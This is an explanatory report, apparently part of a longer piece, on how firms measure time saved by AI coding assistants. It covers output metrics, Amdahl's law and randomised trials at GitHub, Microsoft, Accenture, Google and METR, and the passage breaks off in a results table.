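# How much time AI coding assistants save in companies: the evidence from firms

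## How software work is measured and what coding assistants do

AI coding assistants are programs that write, complete or change software code on a programmer's instructions. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, launched the first widely used one, GitHub Copilot, in June 2022. Companies have been trying since then to work out how much time these tools save their programmers.

The published figures differ widely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in an early-2025 trial that experienced developers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI than without it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that the code merged per engineer per day among its own staff rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Better tools explain some of the difference. But METR timed whole tasks while Anthropic counted lines of code, and the choice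 of measure alone can produce an equally wide gap. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that the full set of AI tools multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases of finished software by only 1.3.

### From a request to a release

Suppose a customer of an accounting-software firm asks for a button that downloads invoices as a spreadsheet. Someone records the request as an issue, a task description in the team's tracker, and the team debates what the button should do. A developer takes the issue and creates a branch, a separate version of the code to work in. As she works, she saves each set of related edits with a short note as a commit, the smallest recorded unit of work. Once the button works, she submits her commits as a pull request (PR), a proposal to add the changes to the shared code. Colleagues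 read it, ask for corrections and eventually merge it. Days or weeks later, the firm packages merged changes from many developers into a numbered release, and the customer gets the button.

Companies count work at almost every step of this path. The crudest count is lines of code, which measures volume. The invoice button might take 60 lines or 200, and AI seems to make the longer version more likely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, re-examined data from the early-2025 trial for the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa also points to code that people write only because it now takes little effort, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, which worked but which hardly anyone needed. Anthropic itself says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates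 the real gain.

Commits are evidence of work, but each developer decides how much goes into one. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that commits made with coding agents are larger than those people write alone. Counting commits can therefore understate how much extra code is produced with agents. Counting lines includes that code but can overstate its value.

Many company studies measure throughput, the number of merged pull requests per developer. Counting only merged pull requests excludes abandoned drafts, since someone responsible for the shared code must accept a change before it is merged. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used this measure in their study of Microsoft's engineers, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They concede that it rewards small, frequent changes and may miss drawbacks such as added complexity. A developer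 who splits one feature into three pull requests triples her measured throughput without delivering anything more to the customer.

*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how Microsoft measures its developers' productivity, gives a cautionary example from before these tools existed. Pull requests per developer at the company rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, and 78% of developers reported burnout over the same period. Several of the AI effects that firms now publish are about the size of that rise.

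Houck and colleagues also object that pull requests leave out everything before the first commit and after the last merge. They prefer to measure "idea-to-customer" time, which runs from the first planning record to when the customer has the feature. This measure is useful for judging whether projects finish sooner, but few firms have it because they must link planning, coding and deployment records that usually sit in separate systems.

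Counting releases takes less effort and comes close to measuring what customers receive, but releases are rare. Demirer and colleagues had to exclude most developers from their analysis of releases because those developers had published none in the weeks before they started using AI. A new release is also not evidence that anyone uses the changes in it.

### Three generations of tools

An autocomplete tool suggests the next lines as a programmer types. Copilot worked this way at its launch, five months before ChatGPT appeared. For the invoice button, it would have filled in the routine code, while the developer still decided on and accepted every piece. The same editors gained chat windows in 2023, so developers no longer had to copy code to and from a browser.

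Coding agents came into use in early 2025. Robbes and colleagues define an agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The software around the model sends it a task, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The software carries out the action, first asking the developer's permission if she has set it up that way, and sends the result back to the model. If the tests fail, the model can use the error message in its next attempt. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. In the first form of this tool, the developer watches the agent work, interrupts it and approves its actions. The best-known example is Anthropic's Claude Code, released as a preview in February 2025.

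Agents that work alone arrived a few months later. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced one that developers can assign an issue to, as they would to a colleague. It starts a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request for a person to review. OpenAI introduced Codex the same month. The two forms have since become harder to tell apart, because developers use Codex and Claude Code both ways, depending on the size of the job. By February 2026, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22% to 29% of the 128,018 GitHub projects they sampled had adopted coding agents.

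For measurement, the important difference between coding tools is which steps of software work they affect. In the scheme that Demirer and colleagues use, autocomplete only speeds up writing lines of code. An agent working alongside the developer also edits whole files and makes it easier to put together commits and pull requests, while an agent working alone produces the commits and pull requests itself. In all three cases, people still decide whether to release the software. An agent can therefore multiply the number of pull requests without giving people more time to read them, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace with what Claude writes.

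As of late 2026, agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs the company's models. A team also can't hand over every task shorter than the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more (METR, 2026).

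### Time saved and output gained

If a ten-hour job now takes eight hours, the time saving is 20%, but output per hour rises by 25%, because the developer can complete 1.25 jobs in ten hours. In general, a time saving of *t* multiplies output per hour by 1/(1 − *t*). The two percentages are close when savings are small but diverge as savings grow. Saving half the time doubles output, and saving 90% of it multiplies output by ten. The same conversion applies to slowdowns, so developers who take 19% longer produce about 16% less per hour. A firm that advertises "50% faster" may mean that work takes half the time, or that staff produce 50% more per hour, which is a time saving of only a third.

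Then there is the rest of the job. Developers also sit in meetings, design systems, review colleagues' code and deal with outages. If AI speeds up coding alone, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-c) + \frac{c}{s}}$$

where *c* is coding's share of working time before AI and *s* is the speed-up on coding. The reasoning takes one line. Call the old working week 1; the other work still takes 1 − *c*, coding shrinks from *c* to *c*/*s*, and dividing the old week by the new one gives *S*. With *c* = 0.3 and *s* = 2, the same work takes 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of a week, and *S* is about 1.18. Let coding take no time at all and 0.7 of the week remains, for a speed-up of about 1.43. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) carries over to AI-assisted work.

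The overall speed-up now depends almost entirely on *c*, and researchers disagree about its value. Houck and colleagues estimate that the average developer spends about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% when testing and debugging are included. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024. The developers reported spending 11% of their week on coding, 12% on meetings and communication, 9% on debugging and 5% on code review. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, which coincided with a company-wide security push. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which compares several such studies, cites a figure above 60% for a broad definition of coding that includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). The table gives the overall speed-up for three values of *c* in this range.

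| Coding's share of working time | Coding 2× as fast | Coding 5× as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.50 |

The top row is probably the fairest for autocomplete, which helps only with typing new code. The lower rows fit agents that also test and debug. Part of the progress between generations of tools therefore comes from agents doing more of the job, which raises the ceiling on how much time they can save.

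By this formula, even a large saving on coding tasks raises total output only modestly, because writing new code takes up 15% of the day. Houck and colleagues describe engineering leaders who hear that AI cuts the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56% and expect 50% more innovation. Even if that saving applied to all new code, the day's work would take about 8% less time and output would rise by about 9%. The saving will not apply to all new code, since the tools help most with small, repetitive jobs.

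The formula is limited because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, when in fact they change it. In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. If AI lets her write pull requests twice as fast, her old day's work takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%, which is what the formula gives. But she keeps working eight hours and produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken her twelve hours without AI. Measured on the new work, the gain is 50%. If she chooses her tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two figures, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for documents she did not write. The gap between the two measures widens quickly as tools improve. In METR's second example, AI makes pull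 requests five times as fast, and the two measures are 67% and 200%.

A worker who estimates how long today's output would have taken without AI gets the higher number. A manager who wants to know how much sooner last year's plan would have been finished with AI needs the lower one, but that number measures working hours, and the calendar time saved may differ. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same formula to the code that describes computer chips, adds that faster generation saves no calendar time when the output was already waiting for a compulsory review. For example, if colleagues review pull requests on Thursdays, finishing on Tuesday instead of Wednesday does not bring the release forward.

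### Where the numbers come from

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which developers get the tool, or which tasks they may use it on. This is the best way to learn whether the tool caused a difference, at least for those people and those tasks. Such trials are expensive and getting harder to run. METR (2026) regards the data from its own follow-up trial as unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. These developers may well be the ones who gain most from it, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. METR does not sell coding tools, but trials inside companies are funded by the employers, some of which, including Microsoft, do sell them.

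Comparisons over time rely on telemetry, the automatic records of who used a tool, when and how much. They show how output changed when many people started using a tool in their ordinary jobs. Their weakness is selection bias, which arises when the people or tasks that get AI differ from those that do not. For example, developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so their output would have looked high anyway. Demirer and colleagues deal with this by matching each adopter with a developer who was similarly active a year earlier. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also use a within-developer comparison, between an engineer's weeks of heavy use and the same engineer's weeks without the tool. This removes differences in skill between people, but engineers may use the agent most in weeks when their work is easy.

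Usage records belong to vendors and employers, so researchers need their cooperation. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft and disclose this conflict of interest. Demirer and colleagues are academics funded by two university-linked programmes, but they also used confidential Microsoft data.

Surveys are common because they are cheap. They are the natural way to find out how developers divide their week or use the time they save, but they don't reliably measure how much time that is. In the early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's (2026) self-funded survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

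Company statements are free to outsiders because the firm pays for the measurement, but the firm also picks the measure and decides whether to publish. These statements are often the only source on how the newest models perform inside the laboratories that build them. Firms do not always favour the flattering interpretation, as Anthropic's warning about its own line counts shows. But their favourite statistic, the share of code that AI writes, is almost no guide to time saved. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objects that nobody knows how to convert that share into a speed-up for engineers. A team could have AI write nine lines in ten and still ship the invoice button on the same day as before if it spent the saved hours checking those lines.

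## The first company trials: Microsoft, Accenture and Google, 2022 to 2024

Randomised trials of coding assistants began in 2022 with autocomplete tools. Developers now use far more capable tools, but people still quote the early figures.

The most quoted result comes from GitHub's own experiment. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 programmers to write an HTTP server in JavaScript (a small program that answers requests from web browsers) and randomly gave some of them Copilot. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time, so its output per hour on this task was about 2.3 times as high.

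Writing an HTTP server is a nearly ideal task for an autocomplete tool. The program is short, the programmer starts from an empty file, and the model was trained on public code that includes many similar programs. Adding the invoice button is different because the developer first has to find the part of the accounting software that handles invoices, and the new code has to fit the existing code and pass a colleague's review. Even a perfect measurement of the server task wouldn't show how often developers do similar work in a normal week.

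The participants in GitHub's experiment were unusual too. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, point out that they came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and that about half of them earned less than $10,000 a year. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, note that GitHub's result was used in marketing but never appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. They also describe a trial at ANZ Bank in which programmers finished Python algorithm exercises 42% faster with Copilot, so GitHub's experiment is not the only one to have found large savings on short, self-contained exercises. But according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, every later study of a broader group of developers has found smaller savings than GitHub did.

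### Three companies and 4,867 developers

The largest of those studies, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), followed developers in their ordinary jobs. It analysed randomised trials of Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. Sida Peng and Mert Demirer worked on both this paper and the GitHub experiment. The companies ran the trials, in collaboration with Microsoft, to decide whether and how widely to adopt the tool. The researchers only analysed the data afterwards, and nobody registered an analysis plan in advance.

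Microsoft began its trial in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, most of them in the United States, and invited a random half by email to use Copilot. It randomized 616 of the developers individually and the rest by team. The company had planned to make the uninvited half wait longer, but by April 2023 so many of them were asking for Copilot that it gave everyone access.

Accenture's trial ran from July to December 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. It gave 61% of them access to Copilot, offered that group an online training session and asked their managers to encourage them to use it. The manufacturer invited its 3,054 participating developers team by team in random order, but it finished within about two months, so the first teams had a head start of only six weeks. After Cui and colleagues removed people who were not developers, had left or changed organisation, or had started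 using Copilot too early, 4,867 developers remained across the trials.

They measure completed tasks by the number of pull requests per developer per week. The table gives their estimates for developers who used the tool. The standard error is how far chance alone would typically move an estimate from the true value, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

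| Company | Developers analysed | Rise in weekly pull requests | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% |
| All three | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% |

For the pooled figure the calculation is

$$26.08 \pm 1.96 \times 10.3 = 26.08 \pm 20.2,$$

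or 5.9% to 46.3%. The data are therefore compatible with an effect that a manager would barely notice and with one that would change how many people the firm needs. People who quote the 26% seldom quote this range.

The pooled figure of 26% mostly reflects Microsoft's developers, although the manufacturer supplied 62% of the 4,867 developers. Cui and colleagues weight each company's estimate by one over the square of its standard error, so more precise estimates count for more. Microsoft gets 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%. Microsoft's developers were using the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, a much weaker tool than the command-line agents in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of Microsoft's 2026 rollout.

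If developers spent as many hours on coding as before and their pull requests stayed the same size, a 26% rise in pull requests means each one took about 21% less time, with an interval of 6% to 32%. The saving over the whole week is smaller. If the work behind pull requests fills 30% of the week, the same week's work now takes 0.7 + 0.3/1.26 = 0.94 of a week, a time saving of about 6%.

The 26% rise in output at the three companies, where developers were doing their ordinary jobs, was roughly a fifth of the gain in GitHub's experiment. Developers in that experiment finished a server task in 55% less time, which is equivalent to a rise in output of about 126%. *Vibe Coding* describes the three-company result as roughly half of GitHub's, but it compares the 26% rise in output with the 55% cut in time.

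### From being offered the tool to using it

In all three trials, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%.

This creates a problem for the analysis. Researchers who compare users with non-users bring back selection bias. They can instead compare everyone whom the company invited with everyone whom it did not. That comparison is fair, but the people who ignored the invitation dilute any effect. To recover the effect on users, Cui and colleagues in essence divide by the difference in use between the two groups:

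$$\text{effect of using} = \frac{\text{effect of being offered}}{\text{share using if offered} - \text{share using if not offered}}$$

The division is valid only if the offer changes output solely by getting people to use the tool. This assumption seems safe when the offer is just an email. It is less certain at Accenture, where the offer came with training and a manager's attention, which might have raised output by themselves.

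In their supplement, Cui and colleagues report the effect of being invited to use Copilot and the effect of using it, both for the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, before the control group got access. Invited developers completed 3.91% more pull requests than those without an invitation, while the effect of using Copilot was 22.19%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the average difference in use between the two groups, about 18 percentage points. By the end of the 29 weeks, 44.2% of the invited developers had adopted Copilot, but the average over the period was far lower because most of them did so in the last few weeks. If 18 of 100 invited developers use the tool in an average week and each of them completes 22% more pull requests, the group's output rises by only 4%.

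The same division applies to the standard error. It was 3.83 for the offer and becomes 22.02 for use. Here are the two intervals:

- Being offered Copilot: 3.91% ± 7.5, or −4% to 11%.
- Using Copilot: 22.19% ± 43.2, or −21% to 65%.

Both results are about one standard error from zero, so neither rules out that Copilot had no effect. Converting the effect of being offered Copilot into the effect of using it gives a larger estimate but no stronger evidence, because the standard error grows in proportion.

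Low adoption makes the effect of Copilot harder to detect, because a change among a few users is easily hidden by the large ordinary variation in everyone's output. Before the trial, Microsoft developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in more than 60% of weeks a developer completed none. Had every invited developer used Copilot from the first day, the standard error on the effect of use would have been about 3.8 percentage points, and a true effect of 22% would have been easy to detect. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so Microsoft would have needed about 32 times as many developers, or nearly 50,000, to make up for its adoption gap of 0.18. At Accenture the gap was about 0.5, so scaling the estimate from everyone invited to actual users only doubled the standard error. Accenture's problem was its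 small number of developers, who averaged 0.13 pull requests a week, or roughly one every eight weeks. They often work on a client's live software, where every change has to pass several rounds of review.

Cui and colleagues reduced the standard error of their main Microsoft estimate of 27.4% to 12.9 by keeping the data from after April 2023 and giving more weight to the weeks in which the two groups differed most in their Copilot use, such as those of March 2023. The later data were still useful because the invited group continued to use Copilot more than the others for months. This is a sensible way to use limited data, but if Copilot's effect changed during the trial, the estimate applies mainly to the heavily weighted weeks.

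Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without using the random draw, by comparing how output changed among adopters and non-adopters over the same period. This method gives a pooled rise of 6.2%, with a standard error of only 1.7. At Microsoft it gives 7.6%, compared with 27.4% in the experiment, and at Accenture 52.7%, compared with 17.9%. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, because the experimental figures are noisy. Still, differences between people who choose to adopt the tool and those who don't seem able to bias this kind of comparison in either direction, and most firms that have published figures since then had no random draw to check theirs against.

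For a manager who plans to offer the tool and let staff choose whether to use it, the diluted effect of the offer is the better guide. Cui and colleagues argue for using the effect on users, because adoption rose quickly during the trials and kept rising afterwards. But their estimate describes developers who took up the tool when the company offered it, and those who did not might have gained less from it, or more.

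### Experience, quality and a trial that Accenture abandoned

Cui and colleagues report that less experienced developers gained more, based only on data from Microsoft, the one firm that supplied hiring dates and job levels. They split the developers at the median length of service, which was between two and four years. Users below the median completed 39% more pull requests, and those above it completed 13% more. By job level, the gains were 40% for juniors and 7% for seniors.

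These differences are large but uncertain. If Copilot helped both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as the one for length of service 21% of the time, and at least as wide as the one for job level 13% of the time. The contrast by length of service is much clearer among all the developers Microsoft invited, whether or not they used Copilot, with a rise of 15% for newer staff and a fall of 5% for longer-serving staff. This is partly because more of the newer staff adopted Copilot. By the end, 82% of them had tried it, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff, and they were also more likely to keep using it.

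The evidence is mixed on whether the extra pull requests came at the expense of quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a given pull request rose by about 10%, and the time between submission and merging did not clearly change. Accenture's data are more troubling. Its developers ran 92% more builds, in which the computer turns source code into a working program, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Perhaps they were accepting suggestions and compiling them to see whether they worked, in which case the number of builds overstates the increase in their output.

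Accenture had started an earlier trial in April 2023. That month it announced 19,000 layoffs, which included 42% of the participants, and it abandoned the experiment. Cui and colleagues analysed the 204 developers who kept their jobs and found that pull requests fell by 39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. They reasonably left this trial out of their main result, because nobody had kept full records of who in the control group was using Copilot. Including it lowers the pooled rise from 26.1% to 21.3%, with an interval of 2% to 41%.

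### A timed task at Google

In the summer of 2024, Google measured time directly on a set task instead of studying ordinary work. Paradis and colleagues, who all worked at Google, recruited 96 of the company's software engineers and gave them a single task that was closer to their daily work than writing an HTTP server. The engineers received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines of C++ code. They had to turn it into a service that logs messages from a made-up product to Google's internal storage, and update the build settings and tests. The task counted as complete when all the tests passed.

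A randomly chosen half of the engineers used three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and a box for requesting edits in plain English. The other half switched these features off. Google's systems recorded how long each engineer spent in the editor and in related tools such as code search.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The headline figure of 21% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for seniority, daily hours of coding and how often each engineer already used AI. The model uses the logarithm of time, so halving the time counts the same whether it falls from four hours to two or from 40 minutes to 20. The estimated effect of AI on that scale was −0.24, which corresponds to a 21% reduction in time (1 − e^(−0.24)). The 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.03, or from 40%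 less time to 3% more.

The adjusted result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086), but the unadjusted comparison is (p = 0.038). Paradis and colleagues report both, and they call their first hypothesis supported and their second only partially supported. A speed-up seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain because the trial had only 96 participants and their times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes.

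The Google researchers regard their 21% reduction in time as consistent with the 26% increase in output from the three-company study. The match is even closer in the same units, since finishing in 21% less time means producing about 27% more per hour. But with confidence intervals this wide, two studies could easily produce similar numbers by chance.

In the Google trial, unlike in the Microsoft trial, more senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more from AI than junior ones, though the difference was far from significant. Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI could not yet close a skill gap on a task this complex. Engineers who code for five or more hours a day also seemed to benefit more, perhaps because they checked and corrected the model's output faster, but this difference was not significant either. Together, the two trials do not show whether early AI tools helped novices or experts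 more.

Two aspects of the study's design could have inflated the result. Paradis and colleagues were assessing tools built by their own team, a risk they acknowledge. The three features were also already available to all Google engineers, so some members of the control group had to work without help they were used to and may have taken longer than developers who had never had it.

### Three weeks of diaries

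*Dear Diary*, by Butler, Suh and colleagues, studied how first-time use of Copilot changes developers' opinions as well as their output. The researchers invited 10,000 randomly chosen engineers at a large multinational software company, and 228 eligible volunteers completed the opening survey. Some were already using Copilot and continued to do so. The researchers randomly assigned the newcomers either to receive Copilot for three weeks or to go without it.

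Among participants who received Copilot, average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" quickly rose from 2.7 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.9 to 3.5. Trust in the tools did not change significantly. In the diaries, participants described uses that few had mentioned at the start, especially asking Copilot questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. One participant wrote that Copilot's suggestions had made them 50% more productive.

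The researchers learned much less from the telemetry. They compared the three weeks of the trial with the six weeks before and found no significant effect on code changes, pull requests, or time spent coding or building. This is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect, because the trial could hardly have detected one. Only 106 people completed it and followed their instructions, and 64 of them were in the two randomised groups. A quarter of the control group said they had tried AI tools anyway, and a quarter of those given Copilot never used it. Many participants had little chance to code during the trial because of planning meetings, holidays or on-call duty for outages.

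The trial shows that developers can come to like a tool and consider it useful within three weeks, without any measurable change in their output. Companies that judge an AI pilot by a satisfaction survey therefore risk mistaking developers' approval for higher output. METR's trials later directly measured the gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked.

### Speed now and maintenance later

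None of these trials followed the code after it was merged. If AI helps someone finish the invoice button in a day instead of two, but the next developer needs an extra day to understand the code, the company saves no time. Borg and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted code slows down the next developer in this way. Their experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, just before coding agents came into use, and had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

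In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application written in Java. The median time was 30.7% lower for those who used AI, and Borg and colleagues estimate a saving of 55.9% for habitual AI users. The researchers let participants work with or without AI as they preferred, rather than assigning them at random, so that nobody would be tempted to break the rules. The AI group therefore consisted of developers who already liked working with AI, and who probably gain more from it than most. But the group also contained more Java beginners, which would make the saving look smaller, and Borg and colleagues adjust for this in their 55.9% estimate.

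The time measurements were also imprecise. Nearly half of all participants took breaks or spread the job over several sessions, so the researchers couldn't use the automatic records to time them. They instead asked these participants how long they had worked, to the nearest half hour. Memory errors matter little if they affect both groups equally, but developers who expect AI to speed them up may remember the job as shorter than it was.

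The second phase was properly randomised. New participants had to extend one of the finished solutions without using AI. The 75 who succeeded took about as long on code written with AI as on code written without it, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly.

This is mildly reassuring. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in this phase to reliably detect a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation). They had 75, so they would have missed a difference of that size 43% of the time and a small one about 83% of the time. The results therefore make a large maintenance penalty unlikely for small tasks and tools of that generation, but they don't rule out a modest one. Borg and colleagues also warn that companies may accumulate far too much code when it is easy to produce, a danger their experiment could not test.

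### The 2026 trial in India

A much larger experiment took place in August 2026 at an IT services and consulting firm based in India. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered their plan, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, on 7 August, the first of the two days they list for the intervention. The registry contains no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere by early December 2026.

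The design avoids several weaknesses of the early trials. The Stanford-led team randomised 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend, so the trial should detect even modest effects. Each participant works on fourteen programming tasks in two blocks of three and a half hours. One group has no AI, a second has GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, and a third can also use the larger Sonnet and Opus models. The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools beforehand, so low adoption should be less of a problem than it was at Microsoft. The tasks come from an internal application with unpublished code, so the models cannot have seen it in training.

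Half of each participant's tasks come as precise specifications. For the other half, participants work out the requirements from the transcript of an interview with a colleague who does not program. This is closer to how the request for an invoice button would reach a developer. Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will help less with the interview-based tasks. They also predict that it will help people more if they have more coding knowledge and experience, the reverse of what Cui and colleagues reported at Microsoft.

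The trial will not measure time saved, because participants have a fixed number of hours and the researchers score how many hidden tests their code passes. The researchers also discarded every task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt from the written specification alone. That makes sense for a study of what people contribute when they work with AI, but it excludes the tasks on which a company would save the most time.

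## METR's trials: measured time against developers' own estimates

When a developer says AI saved her three hours on a task, she is comparing the time she spent with an estimate of how long the task would have taken without AI. Her employer can seldom check that estimate. METR ran its two trials outside companies, with maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and propose changes to). The trials still matter for company figures because the first one compared developers' own estimates of the time AI saved them with the time it actually saved, for the same people and tasks.

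### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers between February and June 2025. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 commits to them. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for merging code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

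Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could not even use autocomplete. The developers recorded their screens and noted the hours they spent on each task, including corrections after review.

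The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so nobody could look more productive by splitting one task into three or writing longer code. Studies that count pull requests or lines of code don't have this protection.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average was 34% longer with AI, but by chance the AI group got slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

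Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. These predictions were no better than the developers', with the economists expecting an average saving of 39% and the machine-learning specialists 38%.

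A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved her 20% would therefore estimate that the task takes about 149 minutes without AI (119/0.8), which is about 50% too high. Surveys that ask staff how many hours AI saves them also depend on guesses about how long the work would have taken without it.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be perfect. But they misjudged the difference that AI made. The "actual" times in the main analysis are also the developers' own reports. However, noting how long a task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken otherwise, and the slowdown was similar when Becker and colleagues measured time in other ways.

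### Why the tools slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 74 tasks with the most reliable data. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took only about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI code about 9%.

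The researchers then examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. One was that the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes the models generated, and one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw everything away and wrote the code himself. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

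The size of the projects made this worse, because the models sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older versions of the software depended on it. The developers had this knowledge, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Some of them found AI very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One estimated that it had saved him three hours on his first attempt at scripts that run automatically when someone makes a commit.

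The fifth explanation is over-optimism. The developers were free to ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so in principle access to it should not have slowed them down. They seem to have kept using it because they believed it was making them faster. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which could make a longer task feel shorter.

These explanations are tentative, since each rests on a comparison among only 16 people, but they fit the earlier experiments. GitHub's participants wrote a small, standard program from scratch, and those with the assistant finished much faster. METR's developers were changing old, complicated software, and they already knew more about it than they could learn from any model.

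The programmer Simon Willison objected in July 2025 that AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect, and that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. If he is right, the slowdown came partly from learning a new tool and would fade with practice. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among the developers who already knew Cursor, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These findings weaken the objection but don't refute it, because each group was small, and Becker and colleagues accept that much more experience might have led to a speed-up.

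The developers also knew the experiment was about AI, and several said this led them to use it more than was sensible. They may also have done more work on the tasks where AI was allowed. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on those tasks, so some of the extra time may have gone into extra features or tests. However, developers who said their AI tasks had grown in scope were slowed down less than the others.

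The 19% slowdown is a poor guide for a company choosing tools in late 2026, because the models are long out of date and few employees know their employer's code as well as these developers knew theirs. The overestimate is better established than the slowdown. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, developers who believed in a 20% saving were wrong by 22 percentage points. This doesn't justify subtracting 40 points from every company survey. It's unclear how much the error depends on the people, the tools and the work, because METR knows of no other study that both asked developers about their time saving and measured it in an experiment.

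### How the follow-up lost its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing as tools improved. It used much the same method but was larger, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust this approach. The table gives the estimates for both trials. A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

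| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
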